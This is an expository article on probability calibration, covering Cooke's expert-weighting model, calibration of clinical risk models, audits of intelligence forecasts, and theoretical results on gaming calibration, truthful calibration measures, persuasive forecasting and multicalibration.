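Small differences between calibration scores mean little. Hanea and Nane imagine two experts who give identical estimates for ten questions, except that four of the first expert's middle values are exactly right. A correct answer equal to the middle value counts as falling in the range below it, so the numbers of correct answers in the first expert's four ranges are 1, 6, 2 and 1. That expert scores 0.39, while the other scores 0.83, the highest possible score with ten questions. Hanea and Nane advise treating any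 score above about 0.05 as good.

The score also depends on the number of questions, because it measures the strength of the evidence that an expert is miscalibrated rather than the size of the errors. If expert B had answered 40 questions with the same shares in each range, the score would have been 0.006 instead of 0.10. Analysts therefore have to adjust for the number of questions before they compare experts from different studies.

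Most experts score poorly on calibration. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, reviewed 49 studies with 530 experts and found that about three-quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05. If the questions were independent, only about 5% of calibrated experts would score that low.

Some of these failures may be unfair, because test questions are often related. In a study of political violence, eight of the 21 questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016 in different regions. An unforeseen worldwide surge would have made every expert wrong on most of them at once. Calleo (2026) estimates in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* that the 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 independent ones, or between 8 and 15 under other assumptions.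 In Calleo's simulations, the usual score fell below 0.05 for as many as 68% of calibrated experts when the questions were strongly related. Correcting for the relationships between questions raised the political violence panel's scores at least tenfold, but most of its experts still failed.

### Do the weights improve forecasts?

Analysts can rarely check the combined forecasts on the real questions, since they ask experts because the answers are unavailable. Researchers instead calculate the weights from some of the test questions and try them on the rest. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set the weights using 80% of the test questions and repeated this for every possible choice of that 80%. On the remaining questions, the weighted forecast had a higher product of calibration and information than a simple average of the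 experts in 26 of 33 studies. In the larger set of studies that Cooke and colleagues analysed, it scored higher in 42 of 49. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of it scoring higher in 42 or more would be about two in ten million.

The weighted forecasts did better than the equally weighted ones because they were narrower, not because they were better calibrated. On the remaining questions, their average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights and 0.5 expected of a perfectly calibrated forecaster. Their information score was about twice as high, which Cooke and colleagues equate with ranges about half as wide. A planner who needs a usable range may therefore prefer the weighted forecasts, but someone who mainly wants to avoid surprises has less reason to.

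The weights also matter less to a user who wants only a best guess. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' middle values gave typical errors 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted forecast and 1.46 times as large as those of the equally weighted one. By these figures, errors were only about 13% larger with equal weights than with performance weights. Even that difference may be overstated, because the weights were calculated from the same questions used to measure the errors. Most of the improvement over averaging middle values came from asking experts for ranges and combining their probabilities.

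Robert Clemen doubted that performance weights would work on new questions. In 2008 he left out one question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested the resulting forecast on the missing question. The weights did better in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Colson and Cooke reply that this test is biased against the weights, and they use the example of a coin to explain why.

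Suppose one expert gives heads a probability of 0.8, another gives it 0.2, and the coin lands heads on five of ten tosses. The experts did equally well over all ten tosses, so their combined forecast for heads is 0.5. If we leave out a toss that landed tails, the first expert gave the other nine results four times the probability that the second did, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail a probability of only 0.32. Leaving out a head has the opposite effect, so in both cases the expert who did worse on the missing toss gains weight.

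This is a better answer to Clemen's result than to the wider doubt, because Cooke and his co-authors did much of the later validation and judged the forecasts by the product that the model is designed to maximise. Calleo used a different proper scoring rule, on simulated experts and new questions. Weights with the usual cut-off did little or no better than equal weights, because nearly all the weight went to one or two experts. Weights without a cut-off reduced the loss by 13% to 19%. Correcting for related questions did not improve the combined forecasts, because a test that is too harsh on every expert can still rank them correctly.

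Cooke's weights can help only if some experts are reliably better than others. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports that, for panels of language models, a simple average was competitive when all the models were strong, but Cooke's weights showed a clearer advantage when the panel included unreliable ones.

Cooke and colleagues tested whether human experts differ by more than luck. For each of 49 studies, they shuffled the answers to each question among the panel's members 1,000 times. If only luck separated the experts, the real panel's average calibration score should have beaten 95% of the shuffled averages in two or three studies. It did so in 20. Experts therefore differ consistently on the test questions, but the same people may not be best on the real questions.

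How far good calibration on test questions justifies trust in an expert's other forecasts depends on how closely the two sets of questions match. Hanea and Nane recommend using at least 15 test questions, all on the same subject and in exactly the same format as the forecasts. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten. The best test questions concern something that will soon be known. For a study of vaccination in 2030, an analyst might ask experts in November to predict the vaccination figures due in an official report in December.

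Long experience in a subject is a poor substitute for a test of calibration. In *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009) describe a study in which blackjack dealers, who see thousands of hands a week, were no better calibrated about how often certain hands occur than people who had never dealt. Wright and colleagues advise checking whether experts have had useful feedback before asking them for probabilities. If nobody can check the forecasts, perhaps because the events are far off, they think an analyst can ensure only that the probabilities are coherent.

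Bolger and Rowe later published a critical evaluation of the classical model. In his reply, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), Cooke objected that their evaluation did not use the extensive public data on experts' performance. In the interview *Building on Foundations* (2021), he describes an agreement in which experts accept the method before they see the result, and anyone who later rejects the result has to show what was wrong with the method. He doesn't claim that experts must come to believe the combined forecast.

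### Choosing a medical risk model

A clinical prediction model estimates a patient's risk of an event such as a heart attack from facts like age and blood pressure. Doctors often offer treatment when the risk passes a threshold, so a model that overstates risk leads them to treat people who don't need it. Researchers check a model's calibration on new patients to decide whether clinics should adopt it, correct it first or reject it.

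Ben Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*.

| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Mean | The average predicted risk equals the overall rate of the event. |
| Weak | In addition, the predictions are not too extreme or too moderate overall. |
| Moderate | Of the patients with a predicted risk of R%, R% have the event, for every R. |
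| Strong | The predicted risk is right for every combination of the patient characteristics in the model. |

A model is weakly calibrated if fitting the log-odds correction to its record would leave its predictions unchanged. It can still be wrong at particular levels of risk if its calibration curve is above the diagonal in some places and below it in others. Moderate calibration, which is calibration as ordinarily defined, rules out those errors. But a moderately calibrated model can still be wrong about particular kinds of patient, for example if its errors for smokers and non-smokers cancel out.

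Van Calster and colleagues call strong calibration "utopic" and advise against aiming for it. Even moderate calibration takes a lot of data to check. A common suggestion is to draw a calibration curve only with at least 200 patients who had the event and 200 who did not. For a condition that affects 2% of patients, getting 200 events takes about 10,000 patients.

Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, adopted an earlier description of calibration as the "Achilles heel" of predictive analytics. They complained that researchers paid it little attention, although a poorly calibrated model can mislead doctors and harm patients. One cause of poor calibration is overfitting, in which a model learns accidental features of the patients used to build it. Another is a difference between populations. A model from a hospital where a disease is common may still rank patients correctly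 in a town where the disease is rare, but overstate everyone's risk.

The pooled cohort equations show how large such errors can be. American guidelines adopted this model in 2013 to help doctors decide who should take statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Jamal Rana and colleagues (2016) tested it on 307,591 members of a Californian health plan who did not have diabetes. It ranked patients fairly well. When a patient who later had a heart attack or stroke was compared with one who did not, the first had the higher predicted risk about 74% of the time. But the predicted risks were several times too high.

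| Predicted five-year risk | Observed five-year risk |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | 0.20% |
| 2.5% to 3.75% | 0.65% |
| 3.75% to 5% | 0.90% |
| 5% or more | 1.85% |

The guidelines suggested considering a statin for patients with a ten-year risk of at least 7.5%, or roughly 3.75% over five years. Patients just above that threshold had an actual five-year risk of about 0.9%. Some patients may have started treatment during the study, but a drug that cut their risk by a quarter could not explain a fourfold gap. The American Heart Association published new equations, called PREVENT, in 2023.

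Poor calibration can change how many people are selected for treatment. In a British study of about two million patients, Gary Collins and Douglas Altman (2012) compared two models of heart disease and stroke risk, QRISK2 and a version of the American Framingham model that official guidance had recommended. The models ranked patients about equally well, but Framingham overstated the risks. If treatment started at a ten-year risk of 20%, QRISK2 would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while Framingham would have selected 206.

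Researchers use **net benefit** to measure whether decisions based on a model do more good than harm. For a treatment threshold t,

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{needed treatments}}{n} - \frac{\text{unneeded treatments}}{n}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

where n is the number of patients, and a treatment counts as needed if the patient would otherwise have had the event. A threshold of 20% implies that one needed treatment is worth four unneeded ones. In an invented example, a calibrated model selects 100 of 1,000 patients, 30 of whom would have had a heart attack. Its net benefit is (30 − 70/4)/1,000, or 0.0125. A second model ranks patients in the same order but overstates their risks, so it selects another 100 patients, of whom only 10 would have had one. Its net benefit is (40 − 160/4)/1,000, which is zero. Doctors would do as well by treating nobody.

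Current guidance recommends reporting calibration alongside other measures of a clinical prediction model's performance. TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist that Collins and colleagues published in 2024, covers models built with traditional statistics or machine learning. Its reporting items include how researchers measured ranking, calibration and clinical usefulness, how the model performed in important subgroups, and any recalibration. In 2025 Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 performance measures and recommended a core set: a measure of ranking, a calibration plot, net benefit, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the event. Reviewers can use PROBAST+AI, also from 2025, to judge whether a study is likely to be biased. None of this guidance sets a pass mark for calibration, because how much error a clinic can accept depends on the treatment and the decision threshold.

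### Auditing intelligence forecasts

Intelligence agencies can check their calibration only if they attach numbers to their forecasts. The US Defense Intelligence Agency began using numerical probabilities in 1976 and dropped them a few years later for lack of validation, according to Cooke and colleagues.

Mandel and Barnes could carry out their 2014 audit of Canadian strategic intelligence because the analysts had given their forecasts numerical probabilities. The 1,514 forecasts were underconfident, more so for harder forecasts and for those that mattered more to policy. An analyst may have more to lose from a confident mistake on an important subject. Correcting the probabilities afterwards removed much of the underconfidence. Their 2018 study of forecasting skill in strategic intelligence again found that the analysts did well.

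Such an audit helps managers decide whether to keep using numbers and whether to ask analysts for more or less caution. It also helps readers decide whether to take a 75% forecast at face value. Mandel and Barnes also checked resolution, which is how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. The analysts did this very well, and senior analysts did it better than junior ones. Few of the forecasts were between 40% and 60%, so the analysts were not avoiding commitment by staying near the middle of the scale.

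However, the analysts largely chose what to forecast. They could leave out questions on which they had nothing definite to say, but a minister may ask about exactly those. Results are less encouraging when someone else sets the questions. Jeffrey Friedman (2025) collected more than 60,000 probability judgements from nearly 2,000 national security officials, mostly from NATO countries and their partners, and found that the officials were heavily overconfident. Many of Friedman's questions were about facts rather than future events, and the officials answered them alone, without the review that finished intelligence reports get. The two results are therefore compatible, and neither shows how well calibrated an analyst is when answering a minister's question on the spot.

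Reports that use only words are harder to audit. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner (2018) compared American intelligence reports with a prediction market in which intelligence staff bet on the same events, and found that the market was more accurate. But many of the reports gave no numbers, so Stastny and Lehner had other analysts read them and estimate the probabilities they implied. Mandel objected that it was too soon to call the reports less accurate, because the comparison depended on these readers. If an author wrote "likely" to mean 80% and a reader took it to mean 65%, the audit would score the report as a 65% forecast.

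Forecasting tournaments avoid this problem by asking for numbers from the start, and their organisers use the results to choose forecasters. The Good Judgment Project picked its "superforecasters", about 2% of its participants, by their Brier scores, which reward resolution as well as calibration. Colson and Cooke compare this to giving the other 98% a weight of zero. Cooke says in the interview that the method takes too much time and too many people for most scientific and engineering questions, where a panel may have only about ten experts.

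Cooke also objects to adding up Brier scores. Someone who gives heads a probability of 0.5 on each of 100 tosses gets the same total whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, although the second result shows the forecasts were badly calibrated. Cooke's calibration score compares the whole set of forecasts with the observed frequencies, so it would differ between the two cases. Tournament organizers can see the difference by plotting a calibration curve alongside the Brier score.

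Intelligence forecasts are also harder to judge than rain forecasts, because the people who read them can change what happens. Wright and colleagues illustrate this with a waiter who gives poor service to customers he expects to tip badly, then takes their small tips as proof that he was right. A warning can have the opposite effect. If a government acts on a warning of an 80% chance of an attack and prevents it, an auditor who looks only at the outcome will count the forecast against the analyst.

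## Can a forecaster be well calibrated without skill or honesty?

A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing anything about tomorrow's weather. If it rains on 20% of days, they only have to say 20% every day. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld used Chicago as an example in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985). Saying 20% every day there gives excellent calibration but a Brier score of about 0.16, worse than the 0.13 or so that working forecasters get. In Murphy's split, this constant forecast has no resolution, so its Brier score is just the uncertainty term, 0.2 × 0.8.

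The forecaster doesn't even need to know the climate in advance. In a rule Dawid describes, the forecast probability of rain is the number of rainy days so far plus 1, divided by the total number of days so far plus 2. After 19 rainy days out of 98, the forecast is 20/100. If the share of rainy days converges to a fixed value, the forecasts converge to the same value and are calibrated in the long run.

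This holds even if the weather comes in spells, which the rule doesn't take into account. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and each day has an 80% chance of repeating the previous day's weather. The rule's forecasts settle near 50%, and it rains on half of those days. An examiner would find the problem only by separating out the days that follow rain, when it rains 80% of the time.

### Shading a forecast to improve the record

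A skilled forecaster may improve their calibration by hiding what they know. Suppose a forecaster has said 50% on 100 days and it rained on 47 of them. They are now certain that a storm will arrive tomorrow. An honest forecast of 100% would leave their record for 50% forecasts unchanged. Saying 50% instead would add a rainy day to that record, bringing it to 48 out of 101. After six such storms, it would be 53 out of 106, exactly the 50% they forecast.

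| Forecast before each of the six storms | Expected calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, as believed | 0.028 | 0.015 | 0.236 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |

A calibration score is therefore improper, because forecasters can sometimes expect a better score from stating something they don't believe. It compares totals for groups of days, so a new error in one direction can cancel an old error in the other. The Brier score averages separate scores for each day, so tomorrow's forecast can't make up for last week's errors, and forecasters expect their best score from stating what they believe. Shading removes the miscalibration from the Brier score too, but the loss of resolution worsens the score by more than this improves it.

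Dawid notes that this kind of cheating has limits, because it may fail a check on a different selection of days. An examiner who picked out the days when radar showed an approaching storm would find six forecasts of 50% and rain on all six days.

### Why coherent forecasters expect to be calibrated

Forecasters are coherent if their probabilities obey the rules of probability. Coherent forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next forecast are sure that they will be calibrated in the long run. John Pratt proved a version of this in an unpublished 1962 paper, and Dawid proved a much more general one in 1982.

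1. Each evening the forecaster states a probability p of rain for the next day. The error is 1 − p if it rains and −p if it doesn't.
2. By the forecaster's own lights the expected error is p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p, which is zero, whatever has happened so far.
3. The errors are therefore like winnings in a fair game. An examiner may choose which days to count, as long as they decide about each day before its outcome. They are then like a gambler who chooses when to bet, which cannot make a fair game favourable.
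4. As the number of bets grows, the average winnings in such a game approach zero with probability 1. On the chosen days, the average forecast and the frequency of rain therefore come together.
5. If the examiner chooses the days with forecasts close to 30%, it must in the long run rain on about 30% of them, and likewise for every other forecast.

The "probability 1" in the fourth step is the forecaster's own probability. In a published comment on Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane imagined someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent, so the theorem applies to them, though Kadane expected them to be proved wrong soon.

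Seidenfeld concluded that long-run calibration cannot separate good coherent forecasters from bad ones. Every coherent forecaster is almost sure of passing the test, so expecting to pass is no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another.

Dawid thought the theorem was a problem for coherence. A coherent forecaster must give zero probability to being miscalibrated in the long run, although real forecasters often have poor records. A coherent forecaster also can't correct their forecasts after a bad record without becoming incoherent, because they already knew the record when they made the forecasts. Dawid proposed that people treat their own probabilities as tentatively as they would a statistical system for medical diagnosis, and revise those probabilities when they clearly fail, even though this breaks the rules of coherence.

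Kadane saw less of a problem. A complete set of probabilities already includes how the person would respond to every possible record, and no finite record can contradict a claim about the infinite future. *The calibration question* argues that every coherent opinion is well calibrated. It also proposes that a subjectivist could attribute a bad experience to luck, but would have to weigh that explanation against a sense of how inadequate their own knowledge was.

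Seidenfeld is right about what forecasters can expect of themselves, but users can check the forecasts against what happened. The first dry odd-numbered day proves Kadane's forecaster wrong, however sure they were. Dawid also showed that, under mild conditions, forecasts will actually become calibrated if the forecaster's model includes the process that produces the weather. Poor calibration over a long period is therefore evidence against the model. Good calibration is weaker evidence for it, because some wrong models are also well calibrated, as the rule that ignored wet spells was.

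### A method that works against any weather

Dawid wondered whether a coherent forecaster could be calibrated whatever happened, and thought it doubtful but not impossible. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that it is impossible. The simplest example is a place where it rains if the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points, so nobody who calculates forecasts from past events by a fixed rule can be calibrated there, whether they are coherent or not.

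Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that a forecaster can avoid this problem by choosing the forecast partly at random. An adversary who picks the events may know the forecaster's method and every earlier forecast, but not how today's random choice will turn out. Their method achieves calibration in the long run whatever the sequence of events. According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, several journals rejected the paper without review on the grounds that the result "cannot be true". It came out as a technical report in 1991 and in a journal only in 1998.

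*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives a simpler version. Suppose the forecaster uses only multiples of 10% and keeps a running gap for each one. The gap is the number of rainy days that followed that forecast minus the number the forecast implied.

1. Calculate the gaps. Say that it rained on 46 of the 100 days with a forecast of 40%, a gap of +6, and on 47 of the 100 days with a forecast of 50%, a gap of −3.
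2. If any forecast has a gap of zero, state that forecast.
3. Otherwise, find two neighbouring forecasts of which the lower has had too much rain and the higher too little. There is always such a pair, because 0% can never have too little rain and 100% can never have too much.
4. Choose between the two at random, with probabilities that make their average gap zero. Here the forecaster says 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3, since 1/3 × 6 − 2/3 × 3 = 0.

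If it rains, the gap at 50% shrinks to −2.5 or the gap at 40% grows to 6.6, depending on which forecast the forecaster stated. If it stays dry, the gap at 50% grows to −3.5 or the gap at 40% shrinks to 5.6. Averaged over the random choice, the sum of the squared gaps rises by about 0.7 if it rains and 0.6 if it doesn't, so neither outcome worsens calibration much. By comparison, if a forecaster said 50% every day in a place where it always rained, the gap would be 50 after 100 days, and the next day would add about 50 to its square.

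Much of the remaining rise comes from the difference between the two neighbouring forecasts, so a finer scale reduces it. With a small change to the rule, the long-run calibration error is at most about half a step, or 5 percentage points here. The random choice can also be almost invisible, since randomising between such close forecasts hides only the last digit, as Foster (1999) remarks in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*.

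The method needs only a list of past forecasts and outcomes. It uses no meteorology and works equally well on a mix of elections, football matches and showers. Foster and Hart call it "backcasting" because it makes up for errors in the past record without predicting anything.

Hart's own proof shows why such a method must exist, without constructing it. If the forecaster knew nature's strategy for choosing the weather, even a partly random one, they could be calibrated just by stating the true chance each day, rounded to the nearest allowed value. So the forecaster has a calibrated reply to each strategy. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 then implies that one reply works against all of them. That step isn't valid in general, but it is in games with finitely many moves if the players may randomise. Hart also shows that an average calibration error of at most 1/N is achievable in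 N³ days, which means 1,000 days for an error of 0.1 and a million for 0.01.

The guarantee fails if someone who controls the event sees the forecast first. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) describes an agent who makes the event happen only when the published forecast is below 50%. This problem doesn't affect weather forecasts, but it can arise in elections and markets, where voters and investors read the forecasts. Foster and Hart show that a method without randomness can stay calibrated even when forecasts are seen in advance, if the calibration test is less strict and gradually merges the records of neighbouring forecasts.

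Foster and Hart suggest that calibration may be so common among public forecasters because it is easy to achieve. By June 2019, the American website FiveThirtyEight had made 107,962 forecasts of about 10%, and the events had happened 9% of the time. Foster and Hart don't claim that anyone there was consciously balancing old errors with new ones, and they add that people also judge such forecasters by stricter measures, such as the Brier score. The error-balancing method does not produce a good Brier score by itself. Hart mentions a later version that is guaranteed to beat another forecaster's Brier score by the amount of that forecaster's miscalibration, but it has to start from the other forecaster's predictions.

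### Tests that an ignorant expert can pass

Foster and Vohra's result started a search for a test that would expose someone who knows nothing. A fair test must rarely reject an expert who knows the true probabilities. In *A nonmanipulable test* (2009), Olszewski and Sandroni call such a test "manipulable" if an ignorant person can randomize their forecasts so that they are unlikely to fail it, whatever happens. Olszewski explains in his survey of this research, *Calibration and Expert Testing* (2015), that the ignorant person needs to know only which test they will face.

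Many tests, including calibration tests, are manipulable, and Hart's argument suggests why. A forecaster who knows nature's strategy can pass a fair test by reporting the true probabilities. Where the minimax theorem applies, there must then be a random strategy that passes whatever nature's strategy is, so the forecaster can pass without knowing it. Making the test stricter doesn't prevent this if the test is still fair.

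There are tests that an ignorant expert can't pass in this way, but Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) prove in *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests* that any such test must use predictions that depend on data nobody has seen yet. For example, an examiner might ask in January for the chance of rain on 1 March if February is wet, and also if it is dry. A service that publishes only tomorrow's chance of rain makes no such predictions, so nobody can test it this way.

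These results concern what an examiner can guarantee with only one expert, no knowledge of the subject and nothing to compare the forecasts with. They don't show that ignorant experts are common, or that they do as well as skilled ones by other standards. In Chicago, comparing the Brier scores of 0.16 and 0.13 is enough to reveal the difference in skill. But a Brier score is hard to interpret without such a comparison, since nobody can expect to beat 0.25 on tosses of a fair coin.

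### Can a calibration measure reward honesty?

Since 2024 computer scientists have tried to build calibration measures that don't reward false reports. They call a measure truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets the best expected score by stating them. Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) found in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* that all existing measures were far from truthful, except proper scoring rules such as the Brier score. Proper scoring rules fail a different requirement, that the penalty for correct forecasts should become negligible as the record grows.

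The main example divides time into blocks of three days. The first day of each block has a 50% chance of rain, the second is always dry and the third is always wet. An honest forecaster gives the chance of rain on these days as 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 100 blocks, the number of wet first days will typically differ from 50 by about four, so the honest forecaster has a small calibration error due to chance.

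A dishonest forecaster can avoid even that. They say 50% on the first day. If it rains, they say 50% again on the second day, which they know will be dry. If it doesn't rain, they say 0% on the second day and 50% on the third, which they know will be wet. The 50% forecasts in each block then cover one wet day and one dry day, so the calibration error is zero. The Brier score doubles, from 0.083 to 0.167.

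Haghtalab and colleagues prove that a dishonest strategy can greatly reduce the smooth calibration error whenever the outcomes are independent and none is close to certain. Smooth calibration error is a standard measure that treats neighbouring forecasts alike.

They repaired that measure by calculating it on a random selection of days, half of them on average, and averaging the results over all possible selections. The forecaster no longer knows which past errors will count, so they can't reliably cancel them. In the three-day example, the dishonest strategy gains nothing, because in each block either forecaster's selected error is +½ with probability 1/4, −½ with probability 1/4, and otherwise zero. In general, the new measure is truthful only up to a constant factor, which means that a dishonest forecaster may still do somewhat better, but an honest forecaster's expected error is never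 more than a fixed multiple of the lowest possible.

### Honesty and protection for users

The repaired measure doesn't limit how much users can lose by acting on the forecasts. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, asked whether a measure could limit that loss and also encourage honest forecasts. They considered U-calibration, which compares users' results with what they would have got by acting on the base rate every day. U-calibration encourages forecasters to exaggerate their uncertainty, and calculating it on random selections of days doesn't fix this.

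Qiao and Zhao prove that no measure can protect all such users, be truthful and also give a small penalty to someone who says 50% for a fair coin. In an invented example, the chance of rain starts at 50%. It rises by a tiny step after each rainy day and falls by one after each dry day, and each step is half the size of the last. Because the steps shrink so fast, an honest forecaster's number for a rainy day is lower than all the later ones, and the number for a dry day is higher than all the later ones. It therefore rains every time the forecast is below some threshold very close to 50%, and never when the forecast is above it. A user who carried an umbrella only above that threshold would be wrong every day. A measure that protects this user must give the honest forecaster a huge penalty, although someone who said 50% every day would get a small one.

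The case depends on an implausibly exact arrangement of probabilities. The conflict largely disappears if the true chance each day also varies a little at random. Qiao and Zhao's own measure, subsampled step calibration, takes a random selection of days and adds up the errors on all forecasts at or below a threshold. It finds the largest total over all thresholds, then averages that total over the possible selections of days. With some random variation in the true chances, honesty is close to the best strategy under this measure, though the guarantee weakens slowly as the variation gets smaller.

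### A perfectly truthful measure

*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, August 2025) removed the constant factor in a simpler setting, where the forecaster makes all the forecasts before learning any outcomes. The paper proves that even in this setting, under the measures then in use, replacing every forecast with the average forecast never worsens the score, whatever the outcomes. A doctor scored by such a measure would have a reason to ignore the evidence and report the same risk of cancer for every patient.

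Their measure, the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB), puts a boundary q at random between 0 and 1 and sorts the forecasts into those below it and the rest. With forecasts r<sub>t</sub> and outcomes y<sub>t</sub> for T cases,

$$\text{ATB} = \text{average over } q \text{ of } \frac{1}{T^2}\left[\Big(\sum_{r_t<q}(r_t-y_t)\Big)^2+\Big(\sum_{r_t\ge q}(r_t-y_t)\Big)^2\right]$$

The overconfident rain forecaster said 20% on 60 days and 80% on 40. These forecasts implied 12 and 32 rainy days, but it rained on 18 and 28, so the total errors are 12 − 18 = −6 and 32 − 28 = +4. A boundary between 0.2 and 0.8 separates the two groups, and the squared errors add up to 36 + 16 = 52. Any other boundary leaves all the days together, with a total error of −2 and a square of 4. The average over all boundaries is 0.6 × 52 + 0.4 × 4 = 32.8, and dividing by 100² gives 0.0033.

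The measure is truthful because of how variances add up. If the outcomes are independent with true probabilities p<sub>t</sub>, the expected ATB is the value it would have with each outcome replaced by its true probability, plus

$$\frac{1}{T^2}\sum_t p_t(1-p_t)$$

The first part is zero for an honest forecaster and can't be negative. The second part is the same whatever the forecaster says. The usual binned measures lack this property because they divide each bin's error by the number of forecasts in it, so a forecaster can change how much chance contributes by moving forecasts between bins.

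An honest forecaster's expected ATB is only slightly better than that of someone who always gives the base rate. Suppose that each day's chance of rain is either 0.3, with probability 60%, or 0.7, with probability 40%, independently of other days. Over 100 days, a forecaster who honestly reports each day's chance has an expected ATB of 0.0021, against 0.0025 for someone who always gives the base rate of 0.46. These figures are their expected Brier scores, 0.21 and 0.2484, divided by 100. The gap shrinks as the record grows, as it must under any measure that gives calibrated forecasters almost no penalty in the long run. A truthful calibration measure removes a reason to lie, but it is still a poor way to identify the more skilful forecaster.

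The guarantee also holds only under the conditions that Hartline and colleagues set. It covers a diagnostic model that assesses a batch of unrelated patients, but not a weather service that learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast. In the three-day blocks, the dishonest forecaster would have an ATB of exactly zero and the honest one would not. For forecasts made in sequence, the approximately truthful measures offer more protection.

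### Steering users with calibrated forecasts

A provider who cares about what users do can influence them and still be perfectly calibrated. Suppose a company sells rain protection and also issues the forecasts. The chance of rain is 90% on a tenth of days and 40% on the rest. Protection costs 0.5 and getting wet is a loss of 1, so users buy protection when the forecast is at least 50%. If the company forecasts honestly, users buy it on a tenth of days.

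The company can instead say 50% on all the days with a 90% chance of rain and on four times as many days with a 40% chance. It rains on half of these days, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and the company sells protection five times as often. If the rules allow an expected calibration error of 0.01, it can say 50% on even more days.

| Forecasts | Days on which users buy | Expected calibration error | Users' average daily cost |
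|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10% | 0 | 0.41 |
| Calibrated but mixed | 50% | 0 | 0.45 |
| Mixed, using the permitted error | 60% | 0.01 | 0.46 |

A user who ignored the forecasts and never bought protection would also pay 0.45. The calibrated mixture therefore removes all the value the forecasts had, but users have no swap regret because no consistent change to their actions would have saved them money.

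*Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm for steering users in this way. It learns from past data and keeps the forecasts accurate on average over the occasions when the user takes each action, which keeps the user's swap regret low. The paper's examples are more benign than that of the umbrella company. A government might use forecasts of farming conditions to encourage a wider variety of crops, or an electricity company might use forecasts of strain on the grid to encourage people to save energy.

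In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) studied how a provider could best use a small permitted error, assuming that users take the forecasts at face value. When the provider's gain depends only on the forecast, the best strategy is to overstate high probabilities, understate low ones and leave those in the middle calibrated. By the usual definition, these forecasts are overconfident at both ends, although Feng and Tang call the error at the low end underconfidence. A provider who gains only from high forecasts, like the umbrella company, has no reason to understate the low ones.

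Feng and Tang note that neural networks often show the same pattern, and suggest that their theory may explain it if the training objective takes the place of the provider's interests. The resemblance is weak evidence for that, since overfitting produces overconfidence at both ends without anyone trying to influence a user. For the same reason, an auditor who finds this pattern in a calibration curve can't tell from the curve alone whether the provider was steering users or had trained a poor model.

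## When can a calibrated probability mislead the person who uses it?

A calibrated probability describes the whole group of cases that receive it, and it can mislead someone who treats it as a description of one case. Suppose a hospital's model gives 1,000 surgical patients a 30% risk of infection, and 300 of them become infected. The model is calibrated at 30%. But 500 of the patients have weak immune systems, and 250 of those become infected, a rate of 50%. Among the other 500, 50 become infected, a rate of 10%. The 30% forecast is 20 percentage points too low for patients with weak immune systems and 20 points too high for the rest.

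Suppose a calibrated model gives each of 1,000 patients a 30% chance of infection. An infection does 1 unit of harm, and a drug prevents it but does 0.2 units of harm through side effects. A doctor who has only the forecast should give everyone the drug, which does 200 units of harm, compared with 300 if nobody gets it. Adjusting the forecast would not help. A doctor who also checks the patients' immune systems can give the drug only to the half with weaker ones. The drug then does 100 units of harm and infections among the other patients do 50, for a total of 150. The 30% forecast misleads a doctor who could check patients' immune systems but assumes the model has already taken them into account.

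A forecaster can also use an average to treat people unfairly. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a lender that gives every member of a disadvantaged community the same low chance of repaying a loan. If that number is the community's average repayment rate, the forecasts are calibrated even within the community, yet the lender turns away members who would very probably repay.

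### Calibration within many groups

Their remedy is multicalibration. The analyst lists groups of people, which may overlap, and requires the forecasts to be calibrated within each one:

$$P(\text{event} \mid \text{forecast} = p,\ \text{person in } S) \approx p \quad \text{for every listed group } S$$

The choice of groups matters. In this invented example, the four kinds of patient are equally common and a model predicts a 30% risk for every patient.

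| Actual risk | Smokers | Non-smokers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Men | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| All | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The model is calibrated for women, men, smokers and non-smokers, so it passes if the list contains only those four groups. It is still wrong about every patient in the table. Adding "women who smoke" to the list exposes the error.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues build a multicalibrated forecaster by repeated correction. In outline:

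1. Start with any model's forecasts and a record of outcomes.
2. Look for a listed group and a forecast value where the average forecast differs from the observed frequency by more than the permitted error.
3. Move those forecasts by the size of the gap.
4. Search again, because a correction to one group can upset another that overlaps with it. Stop when no large gap is left.

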